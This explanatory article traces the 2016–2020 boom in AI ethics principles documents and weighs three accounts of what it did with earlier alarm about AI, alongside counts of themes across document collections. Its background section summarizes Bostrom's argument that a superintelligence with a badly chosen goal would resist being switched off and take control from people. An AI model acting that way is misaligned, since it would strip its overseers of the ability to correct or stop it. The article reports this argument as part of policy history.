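# The AI ethics principles boom of 2016–2020 and what it did with concern about AI

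## Background: alarm about AI in 2014–2016 and the documents that followed

An AI principles document is a published, non-binding statement of how people should develop or use artificial intelligence. Companies, governments, international bodies and associations write them, and between 2016 and 2020 they published well over a hundred. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues call this the "AI Ethics boom" in *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022). Most of the documents deal with fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. The most famous public warnings about AI from 2014 to 2016, just before the boom, were instead about machines that might escape human control.

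### The alarm

In July 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*. The title refers to AI far more capable than people in almost all fields. Bostrom considers what could happen if researchers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. He argues that such a system could help design its own successors, so AI might move quickly from human level to far beyond it. High intelligence would not guarantee good aims, since a very capable system could pursue any goal, even one as trivial as making paper clips. Almost any goal would give the system reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. A superintelligence with a badly chosen goal could therefore take control from people without malice, and they might not get a chance to correct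 the mistake.

Bostrom writes about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is a wider term for any risk of very large-scale harm, including existential risk.

Famous people brought the book's argument to a much larger public. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended *Superintelligence* in August 2014 and wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Many AI researchers thought such fears were premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared them in 2015 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

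The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston-area nonprofit founded in 2014, tried to turn the worry into a research field. In early January 2015 it held a closed conference in Puerto Rico for academics, industry researchers and people who studied the long-term risks. A mildly worded open letter followed, asking for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". According to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the signatories included AI research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Musk cited their agreement when he committed $10 million.

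By the middle of 2015 the institute had chosen 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got money to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values, and Bostrom was to receive $1.5 million for a center on AI strategy. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University won a grant for making AI systems explain their decisions, and other grants went to research on the economic effects of AI and human control of weapons. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, complained that the Terminator scenario distracted from the real issues. So in 2015 the organized response to the alarm already included topics that later filled the principles documents, and it already avoided talk of killer robots.

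FLI, FHI, MIRI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) are existential-risk organizations, meaning they were founded or funded largely to reduce existential risk.

Worries about systems already in use were also growing at the time. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that software US courts consulted to predict reoffending wrongly labeled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), surveying the field in *Artificial Intelligence*, named lost jobs, malicious use, unaccountable systems and bias as the leading fears in research and media coverage. The principles boom thus had at least two sets of concerns behind it, and we cannot tell from its timing alone which drove it.

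### Why so many bodies chose a text that binds nobody

Soft law is the legal term for norms that bodies agree to or publish but that no court enforces. Marchant's *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* includes principles in this category, along with private standards, codes of conduct and certification programs, and calls the lack of direct enforcement its core weakness. That lack of enforcement also makes soft law easy to produce. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* explains that any organization can create and revise soft law and that it applies across borders, while legislation takes a long time and applies only within its jurisdiction.

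Principles let governments act before they knew what to legislate, and also served as a bid for status. *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) describes how India argued in its strategy paper that it had to "take the plunge" to establish a leadership role, while Mexico used its own to express pride in being the first in Latin America to join an "elite club". The European Commission had a more practical reason. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the Commission's expert group on AI, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the spread of rival guidelines left companies in the single market unsure which ones to follow, and that the Commission wanted one European framework on top of existing law.

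Companies had more to gain from the absence of legal force. A voluntary code can guide a company's staff, reassure its customers and help to hold off stricter rules. On the last point, Schiff and colleagues cite a short book by Microsoft, which argued that effective regulation needed time for everyone to identify the key principles. In the worst case, which critics call ethics washing, an organization uses ethical commitments to look responsible or ward off binding rules without changing its conduct. In *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a report for the Council of Europe, Ienca and Vayena (2020) saw a particular risk of this when companies regulate themselves, because they have a conflict of interest.

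The G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, could agree on principles without asking any parliament to ratify a treaty. Professional societies cannot make law, but they have long written codes for their members. The engineers' association IEEE produced guidelines that ran to 294 pages. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) points out that Facebook, Google and Twitter did not implement them, though many of their engineers belonged to the association.

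Campaign groups and unions could not set rules for anyone, so they published demands and hoped that companies and governments would adopt them. Schiff and colleagues note that many national AI strategies do cite documents or experts from the nonprofit sector. FLI took the same approach in 2017 with a set of principles from a conference at Asilomar, California.

These are plausible motives. Schiff and colleagues, who sorted them into six types, say they had no systematic method for inferring them and that a stated reason may differ from the real one.

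### Timeline, 2016–2020

The table gives the better-known texts, plus two partnerships whose founding statements belong to the same genre.

| Date | Issuer | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Sept 2016 | Amazon, Facebook, Google and DeepMind, IBM, Microsoft | Tenets of the Partnership on AI |
| Oct 2016 | White House | *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* |
| Dec 2016 | IEEE | *Ethically Aligned Design*, first draft |
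| Jan 2017 | Association for Computing Machinery, US policy council | Statement on algorithmic transparency and accountability |
| Jan 2017 | FLI | Asilomar AI Principles |
| Feb 2017 | Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence | Ethical Guidelines |
| Dec 2017 | UNI Global Union | *Top 10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* |
| Jan 2018 | Microsoft | *The Future Computed* |
| April 2018 | OpenAI | OpenAI Charter |
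| May 2018 | Amnesty International, Access Now | Toronto Declaration |
| June 2018 | Google | AI principles |
| June 2018 | G7 leaders | Charlevoix Common Vision |
| Oct 2018 | The Public Voice, a civil society coalition | Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence |
| Dec 2018 | Université de Montréal | Montréal Declaration |
| Dec 2018 | EU expert group | Ethics guidelines, draft |
| March 2019 | IEEE | *Ethically Aligned Design*, first edition |
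| April 2019 | EU expert group | *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* |
| May 2019 | OECD | Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence |
| May 2019 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Beijing AI Principles |
| June 2019 | G20 | AI Principles |
| Feb 2020 | US Department of Defense | Ethical principles for AI |
| Feb 2020 | Pontifical Academy for Life | Rome Call for AI Ethics |
| June 2020 | 14 countries and the EU | Founding statement of the Global Partnership on AI |

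### How many, when and from whom

The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), part of Stanford University's annual collection of statistics on the field, has the best year-by-year count of AI ethics documents, based on data from the AI Ethics Lab in Boston. A second count comes from the *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, a public list by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that studies automated decision-making. The inventory also includes texts on data ethics and robotics.

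| Year | AI Index | AlgorithmWatch |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | not covered | 5 |
| 2015 | 2 | 2 |
| 2016 | 2 | 4 |
| 2017 | 17 | 24 |
| 2018 | 45 | 47 |
| 2019 | 28 | 45 |
| 2020 | 23 | 8 (to April) |
| No date | none | 22 |
| Total | 117 | 157 |

The number of new AI ethics documents almost certainly peaked in 2018, when the AI Index counted 45, against 28 the next year. AlgorithmWatch's inventory lists nearly equal numbers for 2018 and 2019, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the inventory assigns to 2019 some texts that came out earlier, including the second draft of the IEEE's guidelines (December 2017) and Microsoft's book (January 2018). Larger collections are consistent with a 2018 peak but don't establish the year. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) dates 129 of the 200 documents in *Worldwide AI Ethics* to 2017–2019.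 Brookings describes a database of 634 soft law programs, a much looser category, with about 90% from those three years. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, Fjeld, a lawyer at Harvard, remembers hearing of a new set of principles every other day in early 2018.

Who issued the most documents depends on what one counts. In the AI Index data, companies come first overall, and in the peak year they published 19 documents, against 13 from research and professional organizations, 11 from government agencies and 2 from intergovernmental bodies. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues counted, 19 came from companies and 18 from government agencies. Schiff and colleagues attribute 50 of their 88 documents to the public sector, but they include long national strategies in which ethics is only one theme. Together, these counts suggest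 that companies and governments each contributed a large share and that neither dominated.

Of the 117 documents in the AI Index, 93 came from Europe and Central Asia or from North America. Jobin and colleagues found none from an African or South American country acting on its own.

Very few of the texts had any means of enforcement. Haas and Gießler evaluated AlgorithmWatch's inventory when it held more than 160 documents and found practical enforcement mechanisms in ten.

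### What a principle looks like

Google's principles of June 2018 are among the shortest examples of the genre. The fairness principle is "Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias" and the safety principle is "Be built and tested for safety", each with a few sentences of explanation. The EU's guidelines of 2019 are more detailed. Smuha's list of what they cover includes "accessibility and universal design, and stakeholder participation" under fairness and "resilience to attack and security, fall back plan and general safety" under safety. An assessment list turns each heading into questions for the people who build or deploy a system.

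Hardly anyone could object to these sentences, which helps a committee agree on them. They also leave open how large the danger is. "Built and tested for safety" fits a delivery robot that must not hit pedestrians, but a reader thinking of Bostrom can also apply it to a machine that its makers cannot switch off. DeepMind's founders signed FLI's letter in January 2015. Three and a half years later, the company that owned DeepMind published principles in this calm style, with little sign of the earlier alarm.

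## Three accounts of what the documents did to concern about AI

There are at least three ways to explain how the alarm of 2014–2016 gave way to documents as calm as Google's. On the displacement account, the documents pushed catastrophic risk off the agenda. On the routinization account, they turned urgent concern into standing procedures, committees and checklists. On the continuity account, they preserved concern about catastrophic risk in milder or more general language. Hardly anyone defends one of these accounts outright. Most of the relevant writing is about a slightly different subject, usually regulation, so stating them means borrowing arguments made for other purposes.

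### Displacement

According to the displacement account, attention is limited, so more of it for one worry leaves less for others, and the principles documents steered it toward fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. The account also depends on the claim that without the documents, catastrophic risk would have kept more of the attention it had won by 2015. That claim is the hardest to establish, because the alarm might have faded anyway.

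The classic description of limited attention comes from Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, who called it the issue-attention cycle. Americans, he argued, rarely concentrate on any domestic problem for long, even an important one that remains unsolved. The cycle has five stages:

1. The problem exists and some experts worry about it, but the public has not noticed.
2. Dramatic events cause sudden alarm, along with confidence that society can fix the problem quickly.
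3. People gradually learn that a solution would be expensive and would take something away from groups that benefit from the current arrangement.
4. Interest declines as people get discouraged, threatened or bored. By now a newer problem is usually in its own second stage and attracts more attention.
5. The old problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals.

The story of AI is easy to fit to these stages. People at MIRI and FHI worried about superintelligence for years before the public noticed. The alarm of 2014 soon led to an optimistic research program, and in 2016 ProPublica's report on court software drew public attention to a newer problem.

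But superintelligence fits the cycle poorly. Downs expected the cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not, or are no longer, exciting. Biased court software matches this description fairly well. Superintelligence was not hurting anyone in 2015, and it was probably the most exciting AI story a newspaper could print. The cycle would also explain a decline in concern even if no principles documents had been published, since people get bored on their own. Experiments on whether one AI worry distracts people from another are a more direct test of the premise that attention is limited.

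Downs himself did not think that a displaced issue returns to where it started. He wrote that institutions created at the height of interest almost always survive, and that parts of the old problem may attach themselves to a new one. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, checked this against 2,071 creations, replacements and closures of US federal organizations between 1933 and 1982. Across five policy areas, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, though it more than doubled in welfare and rose only slightly in transportation. Housing, which is not among the five, stayed about level after its peak in the 1940s. Still, an issue can lose the public's interest and keep a larger place in government than it had before the alarm. For AI, this means we should compare 2018 with 2013, before Bostrom's book came out, as well as with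 the peak of 2015.

The displacement account can also draw on the charge of ethics washing, which supplies a motive. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that ethics had become the new industry self-regulation, an easy option for governments unable or unwilling to legislate. He described a conference panel at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved, while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. He also criticized the European Commission for planning to base voluntary guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and asked why it did not simply call for applying those rights to digital technology. Wagner still saw a role for ethics, but wanted serious efforts to meet six conditions, including independent outside oversight and a clear statement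 of what happens when an ethical commitment conflicts with the law.

Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher in the MIT Media Lab's AI ethics group, went further in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), calling the promotion of ethical AI a strategic lobbying effort by Silicon Valley. In Ochigame's account, a legislature can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that hardly affect profits, or restrict or ban the technology. Companies tend to accept either of the first two, and a debate about removing bias makes technical adjustments look sufficient. In 2019, for example, San Francisco and several other cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied for milder legislation that included tests for bias.

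Ochigame also recounts a dispute inside the Partnership on AI in late 2018. California was expanding the use of software that scores defendants before trial, and Media Lab researchers opposed using such scores at all. The Partnership's statement instead focused on minimum requirements for using them responsibly. After criticism, its staff added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame took part in the dispute and tells one side of it, but the article quotes internal messages, including one in which the lab's director, Joichi Ito, complained that the Partnership watered down what the lab tried to say.

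Other critics made similar charges, among them the philosopher Thomas Metzinger in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). Nearly all of them meant that ethics displaced regulation. The laws at stake dealt with facial recognition, pretrial scores and personal data, and the California dispute did not concern superintelligence. Ochigame saw fairness, which supposedly drew attention away from catastrophic risk, as a weak substitute for a ban. So even if the charge of ethics washing is entirely true, it is not evidence that the documents displaced concern about catastrophic risk.

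Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, comes closest to combining the two complaints. He argues that industry guidelines discourage binding law, and he reports that none of the 21 guidelines he compared discusses existential threats. The second claim is too strong, since his sample includes the Asilomar principles, which mention existential risk by name. He explains the omission by the writers' backgrounds rather than by displacement, suggesting that most came from computer science, a field whose experts, in his view, generally find the idea of strong AI rather absurd.

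The charge of ethics washing has critics. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that companies use ethics to resist regulation, but thinks that many opponents have started to treat moral philosophy itself as a cover-up. She defends it as a way of judging competing policies, including self-regulation. Smuha, defending the EU's expert group, argues that ethics and law complement each other. In June 2019, less than three months after publishing its guidelines, the group recommended exploring binding rules. For systems with a significant impact on people's lives, it wanted the EU to consider mandatory audits and oversight before use. Smuha coordinated the group and had reason to defend it, but these recommendations are hard to reconcile with a plan to prevent regulation.

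### Routinization

The routinization account holds that organizations turned concern about AI into routine work. Organizations under outside pressure build visible structures. A company might appoint an ethics lead, set up a review committee and give its engineers a checklist. Concern about AI then becomes part of several people's jobs, with forms and deadlines, and everyone else can stop worrying. Such structures can only handle worries that staff can turn into tasks, so vague and distant worries get only a general line about safety.

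Hagendorff's comparison gives this some support. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in about 80% of the guidelines he compared, and he noticed that the most common topics were those for which engineers had found, or could find, technical fixes. The comparison cannot show whether the fixes or the principles came first.

A procedure may also change nothing. Sociologists call it decoupling when an organization adopts a formal policy but its practice stays the same. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organizations adopt many formal structures because society expects them. These structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work, so organizations keep them separate from what staff do every day. A school principal, for example, can introduce a policy to improve teaching but seldom visit classrooms to check whether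 teachers follow it.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, applied the idea to technology companies and distinguished policy-practice decoupling, in which staff do not carry out the policy, from means-ends decoupling, in which they do but the policy has little to do with the intended outcome. They thought AI ethics especially prone to means-ends decoupling because its results are hard to measure. In 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked on AI ethics, they heard that colleagues were friendly and willing to help, but that product launches took priority and constant reorganizations broke up working relationships. The sample is small, and many people declined to take part, often because of confidentiality agreements. Means-ends decoupling would probably be worse for catastrophic risk, because a team can measure error rates for different groups of users,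 but nobody can observe whether a checklist has made an unprecedented disaster less likely.

Why should procedures work in some fields and not in AI? Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compares AI with medicine, whose ethics also rests on a few broad principles. He identifies four things that medicine has and AI development lacks:

- Common aims and fiduciary duties, meaning duties to put a client's interests first. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and professional codes and regulation hold doctors to that aim. AI developers mostly work for companies whose main duty is to shareholders.
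- A professional history with settled norms. Medicine revised its standards after abuses such as Nazi experiments on prisoners and the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no detailed shared idea of what a good developer does.
- Proven methods for turning principles into practice. Medicine has ethics committees, licensing schemes and a stock of earlier cases. Methods for building values into software exist, but researchers have mostly tried them in universities, and they add cost that a company may not want to pay.
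- Legal and professional accountability. A negligent doctor can lose the right to practice. A computing association can expel a member, who can then go on working as before.

Without these supports, Mittelstadt argues, agreement on principles means little. "Fairness" and "dignity" each have several reasonable but conflicting meanings, and a document that doesn't define them leaves developers to make the hard choice. He adds that people often follow codes to the letter or as a checklist. Much of his argument also applies to catastrophic risk, though he does not make that connection. "Control" is as open to interpretation as "fairness", and the field has had no disaster comparable to the ones that reshaped medical ethics.

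His comparison also shows why it is a mistake to treat routine as the end of concern. The Nuremberg Code and the rules that followed Tuskegee turned horror at particular crimes into standing requirements, which still apply long after the public outrage. If AI principles did the same, routinization would be a success. A supporter of the account therefore has to show that the procedures were empty, and cannot infer this from the fact that they were dull.

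Decoupling does not have to last, either. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of how companies set up AI governance, points out that official ethics structures signal to outsiders that a company has adapted, but also leave staff considerable room to interpret policy and change how the company works. A more basic difficulty is that a company can only make a routine of a concern it has recognized. If the people who wrote its principles never had catastrophic risk in mind, the checklists did not turn that concern into a routine, and its absence needs another explanation.

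### Continuity

People often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Lawyers call this an incompletely theorized agreement, a term the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced to describe such agreement among judges and citizens about rulings and rules. Such an agreement helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible, since the countries that supported it shared no theory of where rights come from.

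*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposed such agreements for AI policy. Stix was coordinating the European Commission's expert group at the time and Maas was a researcher at CSER, so between them they knew both principles documents and existential risk. They set two conditions. The underlying disagreement must look unlikely to be resolved soon, and both sides must want to address the same urgent practical problem.

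In their examples, one person may support caution in publishing AI research because criminals could misuse it, and another because of what open development of far more advanced systems might lead to. Limits on systems that secretly steer people's opinions appeal both to opponents of surveillance today and to people who fear value lock-in, in which one generation uses technology to impose its values on all later ones. Activists and lawyers with different time horizons, FLI among them, had already worked together on military AI for years.

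This proposal draws on an argument by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge. In 2019 they called the division into near-term and long-term camps a mistake and asked for more attention to the connections between the two. Stix and Maas develop the case by arguing that surveillance, automation and military uses of AI are likely to become more disruptive as the technology improves, so handling them badly now could leave society more exposed to later dangers. They add that work on present systems might stay relevant for longer than skeptics expect.

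A further reason is that policymakers may treat a divided field as a set of competing interest groups. Stix and Maas contrast the nanotechnology researchers of the early 2000s, whose public quarrels may have reduced their influence, with the scientists who opposed missile defenses in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

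All this is advice on what to do next. It explains the principles boom only if people worried about catastrophe took part in the drafting, accepted general wording because it also covered their own concern, and the wording later helped address that concern. Stix and Maas do not claim that this happened, and they give a good reason to doubt it. They warn that a sloppy agreement may settle on a vague value, such as responsible AI development, which commits nobody to a policy. They call this a "worst-of-both-worlds" outcome, because people stop debating their differences and get no concrete action. Their example is the many existing sets of AI principles. Mittelstadt likewise warns against mistaking a compromise on abstract words for real consensus.

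The continuity account is also too easy to confirm, because a sentence as general as Google's on safety fits almost any concern. To show continuity, we would need to know what the drafters meant by such a sentence or how later readers used it.

### What each account predicts

Each account implies a different process, which should have left evidence outside the published texts. If a topic lost a contest for space, there should be evidence that drafters deleted it and that its advocates lost their seats or their arguments. If organizations turned the concern into procedure, the people who run procedures should have gained influence, and early statements of worry should reappear as requirements. If drafters preserved the concern in milder language, its advocates should have taken part in the drafting, and someone should later have used that language. The table applies this reasoning to six kinds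 of evidence.

| Evidence | Displacement | Routinization | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document texts | Little or nothing on AGI or catastrophic risk; fairness and privacy fill the space | Safety appears as tests, reviews and oversight duties | General wording on safety and control that covers advanced systems, with some explicit mentions |
| Successive drafts | Drafters delete passages on long-term risk and put nothing in their place | Drafters turn such passages into requirements or checklist questions | Drafters soften such passages but keep their scope |
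| Membership of drafting bodies | Existential-risk organizations are absent, outnumbered or leave | Lawyers, compliance staff and standards experts gain influence | Existential-risk organizations take part and endorse the result |
| Company conduct | Money and staff move from long-term safety to fairness and transparency | Committees and reviews multiply, often with little effect on products | Work on the safety of advanced systems continues under the principles |
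| Press coverage | Coverage of catastrophic risk falls after the documents appear, as coverage of other harms grows | Coverage of AI dangers becomes less urgent and more about compliance | Coverage of catastrophic risk holds up, often alongside nearer harms |
| Later law | Lawmakers ignore catastrophic risk until a new alarm from elsewhere | Lawmakers make assessments, records and audits compulsory | Lawmakers address catastrophic risk with ideas or wording from the principles |

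Several of these predictions overlap. A calm sentence about safety could be all that remains of a displaced topic, the heading of a procedure or a deliberate compromise, so we can't use such wording to choose between the accounts. Complete silence about AGI is more informative and counts against continuity, but drafters who had never considered the subject would also have left it out. We would expect both decoupling and ethics washing to produce an ethics committee that changes no products, and such a committee is not evidence about catastrophic risk unless that risk was part of its job.

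The membership of a drafting group is stronger evidence against the continuity account than for it. The account is much weaker for a document that nobody from an existential-risk organization helped write, but a member who did take part may still have lost the argument. A fall in press coverage fits both displacement and the normal course of Downs's cycle, though a decline that began before 2017 could hardly have been caused by the documents, since most of them came later. Compulsory audits in a later law fit routinization and continuity equally well, unless the law names the dangers the audits are meant to find.

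Drafts can distinguish the accounts better than finished texts because they show whether drafters deleted a concern, turned it into a checklist question or softened its wording. Records of why drafters made a change are even better. The right account may also differ by issuer, since a company with products to sell and a nonprofit founded to prevent catastrophe had little reason to treat concern about AI the same way.

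## Counts of themes across collections of documents

Researchers have studied the texts of the principles documents mostly through content analysis, coding them by theme and counting how often each theme appears. In the best-known example, Jobin and colleagues found 11 ethical principles in 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The other six principles each appeared in fewer than half.

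Six other studies used different collections and categories. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, made the earliest of the seven comparisons, using keywords. Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, compared a small group of prominent documents. Hagendorff examined both what guidelines share and what they leave out. Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, looked for differences between governments, companies and nongovernmental organizations (NGOs). Corrêa and colleagues gathered documents from 37 countries, and Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping AI Ethics*, used software to analyze the largest collection.

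| Study | Documents | Categories | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 27 | 10 topics | Keywords |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 11 principles | Manual coding |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 8 themes, containing 47 principles | Manual coding |
| Hagendorff | 22 (21 in the preprint) | 22 issues | Manual coding |
| Schiff and colleagues | 112 | 25 topics | Manual scoring from 0 to 2 |
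| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 17 principles | Manual coding |
| Gornet and colleagues | 436 | 10 themes adapted from Jobin | Keywords and clustering |

According to Gornet and colleagues, privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability and safety recur in all the earlier studies they reviewed. The studies share many documents, so this agreement is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems. Jobin's collection includes 18 of the 21 guidelines that Gornet and colleagues list for Hagendorff, and 20 of the texts that Fjeld's team used. The agreement is also mostly on the names of themes. Jobin and colleagues found that documents rarely define responsibility, and that they differ on whether it belongs to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry.

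### How such a study works

Nobody keeps an official register of AI principles, so a content analysis starts with a search. Jobin and colleagues began with four web pages that listed such documents and got 27 usable texts. Six Google searches, for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", added 28. The reference lists of those texts led them to 17 more. They watched for new publications until April 23, 2019, and found the last 12.

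To be included, a text had to come from an institution, refer to AI or a related idea in its title or description, and express a moral preference for some course of action. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

One researcher then read every document and attached a short label, or code, to each relevant passage. This produced 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers sorted those 1,180 into 13 categories, then merged two of the categories into others, leaving 11. They grouped "explainability", "communication" and "disclosure", for example, under transparency. The last step was to count the documents in which each principle appeared.

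Two careful readers can disagree about what a passage means, so most teams have their members check each other's work. Schiff and colleagues had two people code every document separately, then spent more than 40 hours settling the differences. Gornet and colleagues had three people blindly recheck a tenth of the texts they were considering. Their agreement was 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such checks show that a team applied its categories consistently, but another team could have chosen different categories.

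### Choices that change the result

Language is the most obvious filter. Hagendorff accepted only documents in English, as did Gornet's team, while Schiff's team also accepted translations it considered good enough. Gornet's team refused unofficial translations, partly because a translator can add Western ideas that the original lacks. Any worldwide consensus these studies find is therefore mostly a consensus among texts that someone wrote in English or thought worth translating.

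In a small collection, a single document can shift the results. Hagendorff included two versions of the IEEE's guidelines and four annual reports from the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, so two organizations account for six of his 22 texts. Schiff's team kept only the latest version of each document. One of the AI Now reports was the only text Hagendorff added after his preprint, and it helped raise the share of women among the named authors from 37.1% to 41.7%. He uses that share to argue that men's ways of thinking shape AI ethics.

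Fjeld's study also changed between versions. In June 2019 the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2019) presented a draft covering 32 documents and reported that just under half of them referred to human rights. In the final version, which covered 36 documents, the share was 64%. Adding four documents could have raised it to about 53% at most, so the team must also have replaced some documents or changed its coding.

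Differences in document length are harder to handle. In Hagendorff's table, Microsoft's principles have 75 words and the first full edition of the IEEE's guidelines has 108,092, yet each can earn only one mark per issue. He normally gives a mark if a guideline discusses the issue in at least a paragraph, but he relaxes this rule for texts that consist entirely of brief mentions. A word or two from Microsoft can therefore count as much as a whole chapter from the IEEE. Microsoft gets 6 marks and the IEEE edition gets 18, though the IEEE text is over 1,400 times as long. Counting words instead would let the longest documents dominate. The IEEE's two versions contain 43% of all the words in the 22 guidelines, while the principles of Google, Microsoft and DeepMind together contain 0.4%.

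Software can apply one rule to every text, but people have to choose the search words. Zeng and colleagues picked keywords for ten topics and then extended the lists using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. They measured the similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* as the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), ranked candidate words by this score, and cut each list at the first word whose meaning was obviously different. For "fairness", this added "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness". They counted a document as covering a topic if it contained any word on that topic's list.

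Words with several meanings remain a problem for this method. The Asilomar principles use "race" to mean an arms race, while the UNI Global Union's list names race as a possible ground of bias.

Counting by keyword can also produce a very different ranking of themes. When Gornet and colleagues filtered their 436 documents with keywords from Jobin's study, trust came first, with 279 documents (64%), and justice and fairness came near the bottom, with 78 (18%). Jobin's team had found trust in 33% of its documents and justice and fairness in 81%.

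But Gornet's team also reports that "fair" or "fairness" appears in 72% of its documents, and that a shorter list of fairness keywords, including "bias", matches 48%. Similarly, the word "privacy" appears in 305 documents, but only 106 passed the privacy filter. The filter must have required more than a single matching word, so the 18% is a poor estimate of how many documents discuss fairness. Manual coding is the better guide here.

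### What goes into a count of "safety"

Safety is the most important theme for the continuity account, according to which concern about catastrophic risk should survive in general terms like this one. The term can cover at least three ideas: that a system should work reliably, that it should withstand attackers, and that people should be able to control it.

Jobin and colleagues put "safety" and "security" under non-maleficence rather than making safety a separate principle. The other codes for non-maleficence include "harm", "protection", "precaution" and "prevention", and they found the principle in 60 of 84 documents. In these documents, harm mostly meant discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury, though some also warned of cyberwarfare and malicious hacking. The published table doesn't list "control" or "oversight" as a code for any of the 11 principles. A sentence about keeping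 a system under human control may therefore have been counted under another code, such as "safety" or "autonomy", or left out of the count.

Zeng and colleagues grouped topics differently, so the same demand can fall under a different theme in their study than in others. Their safety topic includes "safety", "validation", "verification" and "test", but also "controllability", "under control" and "human control". Security is a separate topic, with keywords such as "cyberattack" and "hacks".

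| Demand in a document | Jobin's principles | Zeng's topics |
|---|---|---|
| Test the system for safety | Non-maleficence | Safety |
| Protect the system's security against hackers | Non-maleficence | Security |
| Keep the system under human control | No matching code | Safety |
| Prevent harm from discrimination | Non-maleficence, justice and fairness | Fairness |

More concern about hackers would raise Jobin's count for non-maleficence but not Zeng's count for safety. More concern about losing control of AI could raise only Zeng's.

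Other studies group these ideas differently. Hagendorff counted safety and cybersecurity as one theme, which he found in 16 of 22 guidelines, and human oversight, control and auditing as another, which he found in 12. Fjeld and colleagues likewise used one theme for safety and security and another for human control of technology. Corrêa and colleagues merged reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness into one principle.

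A separate row for control helps, but it still groups together dangers of very different sizes. For example, a guideline can get Hagendorff's mark for control by asking for audits of credit-scoring software. We can't use any of these figures to estimate how many documents were about people losing control of highly capable AI.

### Common themes and technical fixes

Hagendorff argues that the most common themes have technical fixes, and that values which are easy to express mathematically tend to get such fixes. For example, computer scientists can turn fairness into a mathematical condition, such as equal error rates for two groups of people, and adjust a system to meet it. They can protect privacy with cryptography and use explainable AI to show how a system reached a decision. Companies had already released software for some of this work, including Google's What-If Tool. By contrast, only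 three of the guidelines he reviewed discussed protection for whistleblowers, and two discussed hidden costs, such as energy use and the low-paid work of labeling data.

His table contains exceptions. He grouped the common good, sustainability and well-being in a single row. Software updates cannot deliver these, yet 16 guidelines discussed them, as many as discussed transparency. Explainability is the subject of a technical field, but only 10 guidelines covered it. Accountability is at best partly technical, because explaining a decision does not determine who is responsible for it. Almost all the guidelines suggested that technical solutions exist, but only two contained any real technical explanation.

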